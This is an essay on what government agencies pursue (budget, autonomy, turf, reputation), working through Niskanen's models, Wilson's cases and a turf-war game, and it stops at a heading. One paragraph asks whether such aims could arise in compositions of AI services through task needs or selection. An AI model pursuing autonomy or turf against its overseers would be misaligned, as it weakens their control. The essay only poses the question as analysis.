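# Autonomy, turf and reputation as objectives of government agencies, and whether they carry over to AI services

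## What it means to say that an agency wants something

A government agency, such as a tax office, drug regulator or forest service, is a publicly funded organization that carries out tasks set by law. It answers to overseers, the bodies that can direct, fund, review or abolish it, such as a legislature, a president or a court. Social scientists have long disagreed about what agencies try to get from their overseers. In the 1960s and 1970s, one group of economists argued that agencies seek the largest budget they can get. The political scientist James Q. Wilson later argued that they care more about autonomy, the ability to act on their own judgment without rivals or outside interference. Daniel Carpenter argued that they protect their reputations.

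A city's restaurant inspectorate, for example, answers to a city council that passes the food-safety code, approves the inspectorate's budget each year, and could merge it into another department. The code requires inspectors to keep kitchens safe, but it doesn't specify which of several thousand kitchens they should visit on Monday, or whether a warm refrigerator calls for a warning, a fine or a closure. Discretion is the range of choices that inspectors may lawfully make without asking the council, and without it an agency's aims would hardly matter. Council members grant discretion because they lack the time and knowledge to make those choices themselves, and for the same reason they struggle to judge whether the inspectors chose well.

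### Niskanen's model

When William Niskanen published *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), economists usually assumed that officials acted selflessly to correct market failures, as Weimer (2013) recalls in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*. Niskanen instead assumed that officials were self-interested, and he expanded the argument in his 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*. His budget-maximization hypothesis is that an agency's leaders seek the largest total budget they can get. He granted that officials might want salary, perquisites, public reputation, power, patronage, an easy job or the chance to make changes, but he argued that all of these rise with the total budget, so the budget can stand in for them. The textbook chapter *Inefficiency of Bureaucracy* (2003) adds pressure from the people around a bureau chief. Her staff want more posts, users want more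 of the service, and suppliers want larger orders, so a chief who fights for money finds all of them easier to deal with.

The model has two parties, a bureau and the sponsor that oversees and funds it. The bureau chief knows what each level of output would cost. The sponsor's members know only what output is worth to them, which the chief also knows because legislators debate their wishes in public. The chief then offers a year's output for a year's budget, all or nothing. As Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets*, the chief finds the largest output that costs just under its worth to the legislature and exaggerates the cost of anything smaller. Since the alternative is no service at all, the sponsor accepts any package worth at least its price.

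Suppose that Q units of output are worth 100Q − Q² to the sponsor and that each unit costs 60. One more unit is then worth about 100 − 2Q, an amount that falls as output grows. Output is efficient where the last unit is worth just what it costs:

100 − 2Q = 60, so Q = 20.

Those 20 units are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200, which leaves a net gain of 400. The bureau chief, however, looks for the largest output that the sponsor will still accept and that the budget will still cover. The sponsor will pay at most 100Q − Q², and production takes 60Q. The limit comes where the two meet:

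100Q − Q² = 60Q, so Q = 40.

The budget is 2,400, twice the efficient budget, and the sponsor gains nothing. The 20 extra units are worth 800 but cost 1,200, and that loss of 400 cancels the gain on the first 20. The bureau produces too much, but an auditor would find no waste because it produces every unit at the lowest possible cost.

When production is cheaper, a different limit applies. If each unit cost 30, the chief would stop at 50 units, because producing more would lower the output's total worth and therefore the budget. She would collect 2,500 for work that costs 1,500. Niskanen called the difference "fat" and advised analysts not to expect the bureau to help them find it. In his own numerical example, unit costs rise, and the bureau would produce about 167 units, compared with 100 for a competitive industry.

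Much of this result comes from the form of the offer. Conybeare objected in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* that it holds only for a bureau that can practise perfect price discrimination, which means charging for each unit exactly what that unit is worth to the buyer. The all-or-nothing package does this with a single offer. If the chief instead names a single price per unit and the sponsor chooses the quantity, the sponsor buys 20 units at a price of 60. Any lower price fails to cover the cost, and any higher price brings in less money, so a chief with the same aim of maximizing the budget settles on the efficient output and a budget of 1,200. Miller and Moe reached a similar conclusion in 1983 from a model of bargaining between bureau and legislature, in which the growth of government depends mainly on how legislators choose to oversee bureaus and organize themselves.

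### The evidence and two repairs

Niskanen proposed comparing bureaus with private firms that make a similar product, such as public hospitals with private ones. He also saw a problem with this comparison, because bureaus with potential competitors are the ones that should behave well under his model. A sole producer, such as the Department of Defense, has no private counterpart.

Researchers tried many other tests. Blais and Dion (1991), in *The Budget-Maximizing Bureaucrat*, collected appraisals of the first two decades of work, covering budget outcomes, the votes and political attitudes of public employees, the conduct of officials under conservative governments, and the model's fit outside America. These appraisals found limited support for the hypothesis. Burke (2006), in *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, reaches the same conclusion about most of the tests since 1971, while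 Weimer calls the record mixed and points out that any test must also assume something about how the sponsor oversees the bureau. However, Kiewiet (1991), in *Bureaucrats and Budgetary Outcomes*, cites a 1977 regression study by Thomas Borcherding in which rising public demand accounted for only about half of the growth of the public sector. The ambitions of officials could explain the other half, but the regression does not identify its cause.

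The most direct evidence concerns pay. If officials push for growth because it raises their salaries, salaries should rise faster in agencies that grow. Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group*, tested this with 1980 and 1985 data on 15,000 white-collar federal employees in 45 US agencies, allowing for differences between the employees. Only one of their many tests showed a positive and statistically significant effect. In that test, employees of an agency that doubled in size earned just 4.4 percent more than those in an agency that had not grown, and the effect was no longer significant when the Department of Defense was excluded. The model is about leaders, so the test on senior staff matters more. For senior administrators and professionals, Johnson and Libecap (1994), in *The Implications of a Protected Bureaucracy*, found a still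 weaker effect, about 3.3 percent for an agency that more than doubled in size.

They trace the result to law. Congress caps the pay of senior career officials, applies one national pay scale to all agencies, and limits the number of posts each may fill. Job protection has the same effect. When Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline fares and routes, at the start of 1985, its career officials put up no sustained resistance. Its staff had already halved through ordinary departures, and most of those who remained moved to the Department of Transportation.

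This is strong evidence against salary as a motive in one country under one set of pay rules. It is much weaker evidence about power, prestige or an easy life, which Niskanen also listed, and no evidence about governments that do tie pay to department size.

Two revisions of Niskanen's model keep the assumption that officials are self-interested but change what they seek. In 1974 the economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued that officials care about the discretionary budget, the difference between what the sponsor pays and the minimum cost of producing the output. Weimer, who had been Niskanen's student, recalls that Niskanen was already troubled by his original model because, in the most common case, it predicted bureaus that produced too much but did so without waste. Niskanen took up the critique in 1975. He reasoned that a private manager can take home part of such a surplus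 as profit, but civil service rules forbid a bureau chief to do so, and she therefore takes it as perquisites and as relief from the effort of keeping everyone fully employed. She also has reason to hide it from the sponsor before the next budget round. By 1991 he was proposing to replace the total budget with the discretionary budget as what bureaucrats maximize.

The change alters the result of the worked example. A chief who cares only about the discretionary budget maximizes (100Q − Q²) − 60Q, which peaks at 20 units, so she produces the efficient quantity and charges 1,600 for it.

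| What the chief maximizes | Output | Budget | Lowest possible cost | Discretionary budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| Discretionary budget | 20 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 400 |

The sponsor gains nothing in either case. The remedy is for the first bureau to do less and for the second to do the same work for less money. A chief who values both output and slack, as in Niskanen's 1975 version, would run a bureau somewhere between the two.

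Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, made the other repair, most fully in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991). He separated the money that an agency spends on its own staff and offices from the money that it passes on to claimants, contractors or other public bodies. A rise in pensions increases a pensions department's budget but does little for its senior officials. Their pay is more or less fixed, but they can make their work more appealing. Dunleavy expected senior officials to prefer small, collegial units close to ministers, with policy to think about and little routine to manage, and to reshape their agencies by moving the routine work elsewhere. He called this bureau-shaping. Bureau-shapers may welcome the resulting loss of staff and money, which budget maximizers would resist. From 1988 the British government did move much of its departments' routine work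 into separate executive agencies. That fits the theory, but ministers also wanted the change, so we can't infer from it what officials preferred.

### Where an aim comes from

All these theories treat the wishes of the people at the top as the wishes of the agency. This shortcut is convenient, but it can fail in a real agency. Johnson and Libecap divide the US federal workforce into political appointees, whom the president can remove; senior career officials, who have tenure; and the rank and file, who deal with the public day to day. The three groups face different rewards and risks, so there is no reason to expect them to want the same thing.

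An agency has no mind of its own, so saying that it wants a larger budget describes a pattern in its conduct. Across many situations, the people in it together act much as they would if someone were steering the agency towards a larger budget. This pattern can be real even if nobody intends it, but it must have a cause. Here, "source of an aim" means that cause. There are four main candidates.

Economists look first to careers for an explanation. Officials have career concerns when their present performance affects what future employers and the people who decide promotions believe about them. A bureau chief who wants a larger bureau, an elected office or a job in industry will run her agency in ways that look good to those who choose who gets it. The pay studies weaken this account only where it relies on salary growth inside the agency.

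Members may also be attached to a mission, a shared view of what the agency's central task is and why it matters. John Mumma was the first wildlife biologist to rise to regional forester in the US Forest Service. He openly resisted the George H. W. Bush administration's demands for more timber from the fifteen national forests he oversaw, and his superiors asked him to resign. Money and promotion don't explain his resistance very well. Careers and missions can also work together. In *Public-Sector Personnel Economics*, Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis study how wages and promotion standards can sort "zealots" from "slackers".

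The needs of the task are less personal, since some things are useful to anyone who does a job, however they feel about it. Restaurant inspectors must be able to arrive unannounced, because a kitchen that expects them will be clean that day. An inspectorate will therefore defend surprise visits even if its staff find food safety boring and have no hope of promotion.

The last process is selection, in which some organizations continue and others end depending on their traits. If overseers tend to close agencies of one kind, most of the agencies that remain after some decades will be of another kind. They may look as though they planned their survival even though none did.

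The same behaviour can come from any of the four. The restaurant inspectorate might ask the council for more money every year for ten years. Its managers may want the senior posts that a larger staff would bring. They may believe that bad kitchens kill people and that every additional inspector saves lives; Niskanen conceded in 1991 that some bureaucrats are zealots for their bureau's output. The number of restaurants in the city may have doubled. Or the council may once have had several inspectorates and merged those with shrinking budgets into the others, so that the survivor is the one whose budget form happens to start from last year's figure plus five percent. The requests would then continue even if nobody at the inspectorate cared about growth.

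The council would see the same ten requests under each explanation, so it can tell the explanations apart only when circumstances change. If promotion came to depend on seniority alone, requests that served careers should become less common. New staff from a different profession would bring a different mission and might ask for other things. If half the restaurants closed, the task would need less money. The five percent on the form could persist through all of these changes, until the council stopped favouring inspectorates that grow or somebody redesigned the form.

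The distinction also applies to systems that contain no officials. The online forum LessWrong, following Eric Drexler's report *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines an AI service as an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time, such as a program that translates a document and then stops. A composition of AI services joins several of them by routing, delegation or review to do a larger job. For example, one service drafts a contract, another checks it against the law, and a third sends doubtful clauses back. No part of such a system has a career or takes pride in an institution's history, so an aim that arises only from careers or from a mission would not appear there. An aim that comes from the needs of the task could still appear, because those needs are the same whatever performs the task. An aim could also come from selection, since developers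 and customers keep some services and drop others.

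## Autonomy: why agencies refuse money and tasks

James Q. Wilson collected cases in which agencies turned down money or tried to give away a task along with its funding. No agency should do this if, as Niskanen assumed, everything a bureau chief wants rises with the total budget. In *The Investigators* (1978), his book on the FBI and the federal drug police, Wilson wrote that the dominant motive of agencies is "the desire for autonomy, and not for large budgets, new powers, or additional employees". Ellison (1995) builds a theory on that sentence in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*.

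### Where the idea came from

The sociologist Philip Selznick had already argued that organizations defend more than their income. In *Leadership in Administration* (1957) he distinguished an organization, a tool its owners can replace when a better one appears, from an institution, which its members have come to value for itself. An organization becomes an institution over years, as its members settle on a way of working and recruit people who share it. Selznick expected leaders to protect the resulting identity, and he saw independence as a way to do so. New or fragile values need the most protection, because a stronger neighbouring group with other values can easily absorb the group that holds them.

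Peter Clark and Wilson gave the idea a more practical basis in *Incentive Systems* (1961). Any organization has to give its members a reason to keep contributing, whether money and goods, the pleasures of company and status, or the sense of serving a cause. All of these take resources, and executives worry first about keeping up the supply. Clark and Wilson discuss competition for autonomy and resources among organizations that resemble one another. Two civic associations with the same cause appeal to the same donors and volunteers, and neither can easily explain why anyone should join it instead of the other. An association with a cause of its own avoids this problem. Autonomy therefore helps an organization secure resources in the 1961 paper, and Wilson treated the two as conflicting only in later work.

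Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, explained why an agency might want to lose a task. In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974), he defined an organization's "essence" as its dominant group's view of what its missions and capabilities should be. Officials fight hardest for whatever belongs to the essence and care much less about the rest. They may even try to get rid of a function because it is growing, since growth would bring in specialists with other interests and draw money away from the work the dominant group values.

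Wilson brought these strands together in "Turf", a chapter of *Bureaucracy* (1989), and applied them to agencies of every kind.

### What autonomy consists of

Autonomy in Wilson's sense has an external and an internal side. An agency is externally autonomous to the extent that its overseers let it carry out its tasks without interference and no other agency has a claim on them. It is internally autonomous to the extent that its members agree on its central task. An agency can have one kind of autonomy without the other. If a legislature merges three bureaus, the new agency may have a legal monopoly in its field but employ members of three professions who disagree about its purpose. Conversely, a small office whose staff agree on its central task may have to clear each decision with four departments.

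Ellison distinguishes legal, political and fiscal forms of external autonomy. The US Reclamation Service, created by Congress in 1902, had legal autonomy over irrigation but no authority over flood control. Its political autonomy came from broad public agreement with its work and the support of western members of Congress. The water board of Los Angeles has fiscal autonomy because it keeps its revenue in a separate fund and spends it without asking the mayor or the city council. Ellison looks for three signs that an agency is seeking autonomy: it avoids control by elected officials, resists other agencies that want its tasks, and avoids unwanted functions. An agency that wanted only a larger budget might do the first two, but it would have no reason to avoid a function that came with money.

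Caughey, Chatfield and Cohon, in *Defining, Mapping, and Measuring Bureaucratic Autonomy*, separate independent goals from the capacity to act on them. An agency has independent goals only if its members share aims that differ from those of the actors around it. Its capacity depends on internal resources and external constraints. Their definition therefore rightly makes money part of autonomy, because an agency that can't afford to act on its own judgment gains little from being free to do so. An agency that refuses money to protect its autonomy must expect the attached conditions to reduce its freedom more than the money would increase it.

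### Why a leader might prefer less money

Wilson's argument for why executives would make that choice runs as follows:

1. An agency's executives do little of its central work themselves. Their job is to keep it supplied with money, political support and willing staff, and to defend it against outsiders.
2. As Niskanen granted, they cannot take home a surplus, so a larger budget is worth less to them than larger profits are to the owner of a firm.
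3. New tasks bring new outsiders with a claim on the agency. As Ellison puts the point, legislatures don't grant responsibilities without adding to the constituencies that an agency must serve.
4. Managers cannot watch most of the work, so they depend on staff who agree about what they are doing. A task that calls for different skills or attitudes weakens that agreement.
5. An agency with one coherent task and no rivals therefore takes less effort to lead, and its executives will give up some money to keep it that way.

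Suppose the city council offers to double the restaurant inspectorate's budget if it will also license street vendors, jointly with the police. The director now deals with the council's health committee and the restaurant owners. If she accepted, she would also need the police chief's agreement and have to answer to the committee on public order, the vendors' association, and the shopkeepers who want the vendors gone. Her inspectors, who trained to look for bacteria, would spend their evenings checking permits and confiscating carts. The larger budget would pay for the added work but would not compensate the director for these difficulties.

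Wilson thought such trouble had increased. The Regulatory Review's *What Happens in Real Bureaucracies* (2012) quotes him as saying that the courts had made it much easier for all sorts of interests to intervene in an agency's affairs. Agencies now faced "a fiercely competitive collection of critics" instead of a few loyal allies.

However, the outsiders who make demands on an agency can also defend it. Ellison counts an agency's ties to legislative committees and clients among its sources of power, and an agency that keeps everyone at a distance may have nobody to defend it. The fifth step also does not prove the claim about a dominant motive. Most people would like an easier job if nothing else changed, and Niskanen had included ease in his list of what bureau chiefs want. Wilson's steps show that executives value autonomy, but we need cases to learn how much they will give up for it.

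### The Agriculture Department and food stamps

Roth's *Food Stamps* recounts that until 1932 the US federal government neither fed the poor nor directly assisted farmers. It then began to do both by distributing surplus crops, which is how a department for farmers came to run a welfare programme. In 1959 Congress authorized a trial of food stamps, coupons that poor households could exchange for groceries. Government Executive's *From Farm to Table* (1998) reports that President Eisenhower never used this authority, but President Kennedy started a pilot programme and Congress made it permanent in 1964.

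The programme caused trouble between the department and its overseers in Congress. John Schnittker, under secretary of agriculture in the late 1960s, recalled in a 1989 oral history interview that there was pressure to expand food stamps in the Mississippi Delta whether or not local politicians wanted them, partly for the sake of civil rights. Jamie Whitten, a Mississippi congressman, chaired the House subcommittee that set the department's budget, and Schnittker was sure Whitten had helped to stop the programme from growing too fast in the places he represented. Bob Poage of Texas, another influential farm-state congressman, was also wary of it. Expanding the programme in the Delta therefore risked offending a man who controlled the money for the department's other work.

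According to the policy consultant davekasten, who retells Wilson's cases in a review of *Bureaucracy*, the Department of Agriculture tried to transfer the food stamp programme to another department even though it made up two-thirds of Agriculture's budget. The programme cannot have made up that share in its early years, because it cost about $250 million in 1969, compared with more than $4 billion by 1975. How much money Agriculture would have given up therefore depends heavily on when it tried. The natural recipient was the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The secretaries of both departments testified before a U.S. Senate committee in May 1969. The record included a memorandum of agreement between the departments, but Agriculture was still issuing the programme's regulations.

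Food stamps stayed in the Department of Agriculture, although its officials had found the programme awkward. Farm groups, which supported the department, had realised that the stamps increased purchases of crops and that including them in farm bills gave urban and suburban legislators a reason to vote for farm subsidies, according to Government Executive.

The department's sense of mission is the most likely reason it wanted to be rid of the programme, since its staff thought of their work as helping farmers. But it would have acted the same way if it had wanted peace with Whitten's subcommittee, and its later history fits the mission explanation less well. In 1972 Congress gave the department another food programme, WIC, for pregnant women, mothers and small children whom clinics judged to be at nutritional risk. By 1980 WIC reached 2.5 million people at a cost of $750 million a year. The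 National Academies volume that gives these figures reports that Agriculture Department administrators were among those who praised WIC as the federal government's most successful health or welfare programme. By then the department had a separate service for food aid, whose staff may have had their own mission, in which case the department as a whole had no single essence to defend.

### The FBI and narcotics

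The FBI built its reputation on solving crimes such as kidnapping and bank robbery, which have victims and witnesses. Agents interview them, gather evidence and, if all goes well, close the case. In a drug sale neither the buyer nor the seller complains to the police, so narcotics agents have to find the crime themselves. They pose as buyers, pay informants, and handle large amounts of cash and drugs, some of which they could steal.

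J. Edgar Hoover, who directed the FBI from 1924 until his death in 1972, did not want his agents to do drug enforcement. The Kirkus review of *The Investigators* mentions that he wanted to keep them from temptation and that drug cases were intractable. davekasten adds another of Wilson's reasons, that the FBI could solve a kidnapping but could not "solve" drug trafficking. In 1968 the Johnson administration moved the Bureau of Narcotics from the Treasury to the Justice Department, which also includes the FBI. This was an obvious opportunity for the FBI to take over drug enforcement, but the work went to a separate bureau. The FBI stayed away from drug cases until 1982, when the attorney general gave it authority over them alongside the Drug Enforcement Administration.

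This case is the best evidence that an agency's aims can come from what its task requires. An agency that solves crimes by talking to strangers needs them to trust its agents, and a few corrupt agents can destroy that trust, however the others feel about drugs. Hoover's personal standing also depended on a clean bureau, so concern for his own reputation could also explain the FBI's reluctance. But the reluctance continued after he died. In 1989, seventeen years after his death, Wilson still described the FBI as a reluctant participant in the drug war, and Niskanen repeated the observation without objection in his review of Wilson's book.

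### Social Security and disability

The Social Security Administration originally paid pensions to retired people, and its employees took pride in doing so correctly and on time. As davekasten retells the case, they even cheered when the agency extended its opening hours into evenings and weekends. Clerks could check a person's age against a birth certificate, but disability benefits required them to judge whether someone was too ill to work, and refusals often led to appeals. Employees hated the change. The agency missed deadlines and quarrelled with Congress for years, and morale collapsed.

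This account merges events that were decades apart. Congress enacted disability insurance in 1956. The agency missed deadlines mainly with Supplemental Security Income, a separate programme that began in 1974 for poor people who are old, blind or disabled. In *Agency under Stress* (1990), the political scientist Martha Derthick describes that programme's hurried start and a second crisis in the early 1980s, when the agency reviewed its disability rolls and cut off hundreds of thousands of people.

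The agency had not refused disability insurance either. Its leaders had worked for years to get it, as Derthick showed in an earlier book, *Policymaking for Social Security* (1979). So the case isn't an example of an agency turning down a task. It does support Wilson's premise that an ill-fitting task damages agreement inside an agency, since the leaders gained a larger programme while the clerks bore much of the burden.

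The clerks' discontent had two sources. One was the task, because judging disability is slow and contentious for whoever does it. The other was mission, because the clerks compared the work with an earlier job that they loved. A new agency with no history would have had the same appeals and delays, but its staff would not have made that comparison.

### A test that separates the hypotheses

Suppose that an agency has a budget of 100 and decides for itself how to spend 90 percent of it. The legislature offers to raise the budget to 150, on condition that the agency controls only half. A budget maximizer compares 150 with 100 and accepts. An agency that values the money under its own control makes a different comparison:

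0.9 × 100 = 90, but 0.5 × 150 = 75.

It refuses, as does an agency that values autonomy in Wilson's sense and dislikes sharing its decisions. A refusal is therefore evidence against budget maximization, but it doesn't show which of the other two aims led to it.

A more generous offer can help distinguish an agency that cares only about how much money it controls from one that also cares about being free of rivals and supervisors. The agency now controls 90 of its budget of 100. If it would control only half of a larger budget, it breaks even at 180. At 200 it would control 100, so the first kind of agency should accept, while the second may still refuse. The legislature could instead add 40 to the existing budget, all under the agency's control, for a task that the staff consider foreign to their work. The agency would then control 130 out of 140 and keep its external autonomy, so only a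 concern for internal agreement would lead it to decline.

| Offer to an agency that controls 90 of 100 | Money it would control | Seeks the largest budget | Seeks the most money under its control | Seeks autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, half under its control | 75 | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| 200, half under its control | 100 | Accepts | Accepts | May refuse |
| 140, with 40 of it for a foreign task | 130 | Accepts | Accepts | May refuse |

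Wilson never said how much agency executives value autonomy, so his account supports only the claim that they may refuse money or tasks to protect it. An executive who likes autonomy will presumably give some of it up if the offer is large enough.

Food stamps are weak evidence for autonomy, despite the large sum involved. Almost all of the money went to poor households under rules set in law, so an agency that valued only the money under its own control would have cared little about going without it, as would the bureau-shaping officials Dunleavy described. The case of the armed services is just as ambiguous. In davekasten's retelling, they accepted lower budgets in return for less oversight by the Pentagon, but they may have ended up controlling more money than before. Narcotics money is more informative because the FBI did not want it even though it would have paid for agents, cars and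 equipment under the FBI's command, as in the offer of 40 for a foreign task.

The FBI case also suggests that an agency's desire for autonomy is not only a desire for a discretionary budget. The two overlap, since an agency can hide slack in its budget more easily when nobody is watching, and one that rejects closely supervised funds may be protecting that slack. But drug enforcement relies on cash payments to informants and undercover purchases, which auditors find hard to check, so an agency seeking slack should have welcomed the work. This is an inference from the nature of the work, because the FBI did not take the job and so no accounts exist to test it.

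### Chosen cases and Hoover's other ambition

Wilson's cases refute the claim that agencies always want more money, but they can't establish that autonomy is the dominant motive, because he did not choose them at random. An agency that refuses money makes a better story than one that quietly accepts a new task and hires some people, because the refusal is surprising. To learn how common refusals are, Wilson would have had to list every task that overseers offered to a set of agencies over some period and record what happened to each, which he did not do.

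Niskanen made a different complaint in *Getting Down to Details*, his review of Wilson's book for Reason. Wilson, he wrote, "offers almost as many explanations as facts", and his categories of agency help only if one can tell in advance which category an agency belongs to. Niskanen also defended his own theory, arguing that it described the relation between governments and bureaus in general, just as economists explain how markets behave without claiming to predict what a particular firm will do. On that reading, the food stamps case doesn't refute his theory, but the theory has to hold on average across many agencies, and most tests of whether it does gave it little support.

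The complaint that autonomy can explain too much has some force. After the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, adopted environmental goals, created new units and opened its decisions to the public. Ellison attributes this to its need to maintain its autonomy in a changed political environment. The same motive is supposed to explain why the FBI turned down a task and why the Corps took one on. Unless the autonomy hypothesis states in advance when an agency will accept a task, it can explain any decision. Wilson's argument implies that an agency should welcome a task that resembles its central work and that no rival shares, and avoid one that is unlike its central work and shared with a rival.

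Hoover is a hard test of this rule because he would not take on drug dealers but tried to expand the FBI's foreign intelligence work. In 1940 President Roosevelt made the FBI responsible for foreign intelligence in the Western Hemisphere, and Hoover sent undercover agents across Latin America. Towards the end of the war William Donovan, who ran the Office of Strategic Services, proposed a permanent central intelligence service. Hoover responded with a plan to extend the FBI's own arrangement to the whole world, in partnership with Army and Navy intelligence.

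Wilson would probably have pointed out that he never claimed agencies dislike growth as such. In Law & Liberty's summary of his view, officials care about budgets and jurisdiction but don't simply maximize either. He could also have cited Donovan's plan for a central intelligence service. The FBI already ran intelligence in Latin America and would lose that role if the service were created, so Hoover's bid to run intelligence worldwide was partly a defence of what he had.

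The second reply works for the half of the rule about rivals, but not for the other half. Spying abroad is much more like narcotics work than like a kidnapping case. Agents work under cover and pay informants with money that is hard to trace, no victim comes forward, and there is seldom a case to close. If Hoover kept the FBI out of narcotics because of features like these, he should have wanted to stay out of foreign intelligence too. Perhaps the prestige of the work outweighed its dangers, or perhaps he cared more about an approaching competitor than about whether the task suited the FBI. President Truman rejected the plan and in January 1946 set up the CIA's forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group, which took over the FBI's work in Latin America.

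## Turf: why agencies fight over jurisdiction

An agency's turf is the set of tasks over which it has, or claims, recognized jurisdiction. Agencies prefer not to share it. Hoover was defending turf when he tried to stop Donovan's proposed service from taking over foreign intelligence. Turf differs from size, because a small office can be the only body entitled to do something important. It also differs from autonomy. A land registry may be the only body that can record who owns a house, yet have hardly any discretion because the law tells its clerks what to do with almost every form. A research council may choose freely which projects to support without having exclusive turf, if five other public bodies fund the same kind of research.

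### Territory and Wilson's advice

The economist Anthony Downs compared jurisdiction to territory in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). He divided everything a government might do into zones according to how much influence a bureau has in each. In its heartland, the bureau alone decides policy. In the interior fringe, it dominates, but others have some say. Beyond that is a no-man's-land, where several bodies have influence and none dominates, and then the areas where another body dominates or the bureau has no influence. For example, a restaurant inspectorate's heartland is restaurant kitchens. Its interior fringe includes food stalls at a street festival, where the police also have a say. Rat control in the alley behind the restaurants is in no-man's-land, because the sanitation and housing departments can claim it too.

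Boundaries between agencies shift because events and inventions create tasks that nobody has yet assigned, as missiles did for the US armed services. Downs also held that a bureau survives only while it can show some influential group that its services are worth having, which is harder when another bureau offers the same service.

In his chapter on turf, Wilson gave agency executives six pieces of advice. They should look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight organizations that try to perform their agency's tasks, and avoid tasks unlike the agency's central work. They should also be wary of joint ventures, avoid tasks that would divide or anger the agency's constituents, and stay away from work that has got the agency into trouble before. This advice is meant to protect the agency, and the public may lose if two agencies could do a job well together but neither wants a partner. It also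 doesn't cover what to do when another agency succeeds at a task the executive's agency gave away, as happened to the FBI with fugitives.

### The FBI and the marshals

The US Marshals Service and the FBI both belong to the Justice Department. In 1979 they agreed that the marshals would take over the pursuit of fugitives who had broken parole or probation, or had jumped bail after a conviction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Marshals Successful; FBI Wants Role*, the backlog of fugitives was at a record level and the FBI, short of resources, gave these cases low priority. The agreement made the marshals responsible for most federal fugitives.

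The marshals made the work famous. They lured people out of hiding with football tickets they had supposedly won, or with reports that someone had damaged their cars. In nine operations from 1982 on, they and their state, local and federal partners caught nearly 15,000 felons. They also enticed Edwin Wilson, a former CIA officer wanted for supplying explosives to Libyan terrorists, to the Dominican Republic and put him on a flight to the United States. The FBI had dismissed the plan to catch Wilson as harebrained, and several Justice Department sources traced the feud to the plan's success.

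In December 1987 the FBI's new director, William Sessions, asked Attorney General Edwin Meese to restrict the marshals to pursuing people who fled after conviction. Even then, he wanted the FBI to handle all fugitives in counterintelligence, organized crime, narcotics and terrorism cases. He argued that the marshals duplicated the FBI's work, endangered its agents and could disrupt undercover operations. Stanley Morris, the director of the marshals, replied that Sessions had not named a single case of such harm. He added that there was perhaps a better argument for giving the marshals the FBI's programme for pursuing people who flee to avoid state prosecution. In the newspaper's account of their memos, neither director asked for money or staff.

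Meese settled the dispute in the spring of 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Meese Acts to Defuse ‘Turf War’ Over Fugitive Pursuit* (1988) reports that the FBI kept fugitives who had not yet been tried and the marshals kept those who fled after conviction. The FBI could ask to take over if a convicted fugitive became a suspect in a new crime, and the marshals could ask to stay on a case in which they had made major progress. A senior official would resolve disagreements case by case. The marshals' spokesman, obviously pleased, called this "very nearly the status quo".

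*Federal Fugitive Apprehension* (1995), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that disputes continued under the new policy. In 1991 the deputy attorney general ruled that the FBI should investigate conspiracies to escape from prison. The marshals thought he had misread the policy and carried on as before until the agencies reached an agreement in 1994. Both agencies also pursued a man the Swiss police wanted for a robbery in Geneva. FBI agents interviewed him, and the marshals said the FBI had not coordinated with them. He had apparently fled by the time anyone came to arrest him. Sessions had also claimed that the marshals had no legal authority to hunt state and local fugitives, but the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel later concluded that their authority was not limited to people sought on federal charges.

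Such disputes get more attention than their number justifies. GAO found that only 727 of 28,438 federal fugitives, or 2.6 percent, were wanted by more than one agency, although it couldn't tell how often those agencies had interfered with each other.

A wish for growth does not easily explain the FBI's conduct, since the bureau had given up most of these fugitives in 1979. The needs of the task explain more, because an early arrest can ruin an investigation. The investigation is usually over once a court has convicted someone, and Sessions made conviction his main dividing line. But the Drug Enforcement Administration also relied on informants and undercover agents, yet under the 1988 policy it usually passed its fugitives to the marshals if it had not caught them within seven days. By 1987, catching fugitives also brought the kind of headlines that had once seemed to belong to the FBI. Competition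 for credit may therefore have mattered as much as the safety of investigations.

### A model of refusing to share

Wilson noticed a similar competition inside the Drug Enforcement Administration, whose regional offices received money for undercover purchases based on the arrests they had made. If a network brought heroin from Mexico to Detroit and sold it in Boston and New York, several regions would hold parts of the case. But each had a reason to keep its informants to itself in case they led to a big arrest. Herrera, Reuben and Ting reduce cases like this to a game in *Turf Wars*, a 2016 manuscript that the *Journal of Public Economics* published in 2017.

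One party, the originator, controls a project and can keep it, hand it over or share it with a partner. Each then decides whether to work, at a cost k. If they work, the originator produces *a* and the partner produces *b*, both between 0 and 1. Every unit of output brings each party a benefit *m*, whoever produced it. It also adds β to a prize that only one of them can win. An originator who keeps the project is sure of the prize. If both work on it, her chance of winning is (1 + a − b)/2, so equally productive parties have even odds. Her expected payoffs are:

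Keep: (m + β)a − k

Share: m(a + b) + β(a + b)(1 + a − b)/2 − k

When both would work on a shared project, the originator refuses to share if keeping pays more, which simplifies to:

(β/2)[a(1 − a) − b(1 − b)] > mb

The left side is the expected prize that she loses by sharing, and the right side is the benefit she gets from her partner's output. A larger prize therefore makes refusal more likely, and a larger common benefit makes it less likely. Since a(1 − a) is greatest when *a* is one half, moderately productive originators have the most reason to refuse. Very productive originators have less reason because they are likely to win the larger prize that sharing creates, and unproductive ones have less because they would win only a small prize by working alone. Herrera and colleagues call a refusal a turf war when sharing would have left the two parties better off in total.

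The table uses values from their experiment, rescaled so that the two parties' rewards add up to 100 per unit of output (2m + β = 100). The originator produces 0.75, the partner produces 0.95, and working costs each of them 58.

| Prize per unit (β) | Common benefit per unit (m) | Originator's payoff if she keeps | Originator's payoff if she shares | Joint payoff if she keeps | Joint payoff if she shares |
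|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 9.5 | 13.4 | 17 | 54 |
| 95 | 2.5 | 15.1 | 10.9 | 17 | 54 |

With a prize of 95, the originator gains about 4 by keeping the project, but the two together lose 37. The model assumes that no overseer can order them to share. The marshals' response to the 1991 ruling suggests this assumption is often realistic.

### The experiment

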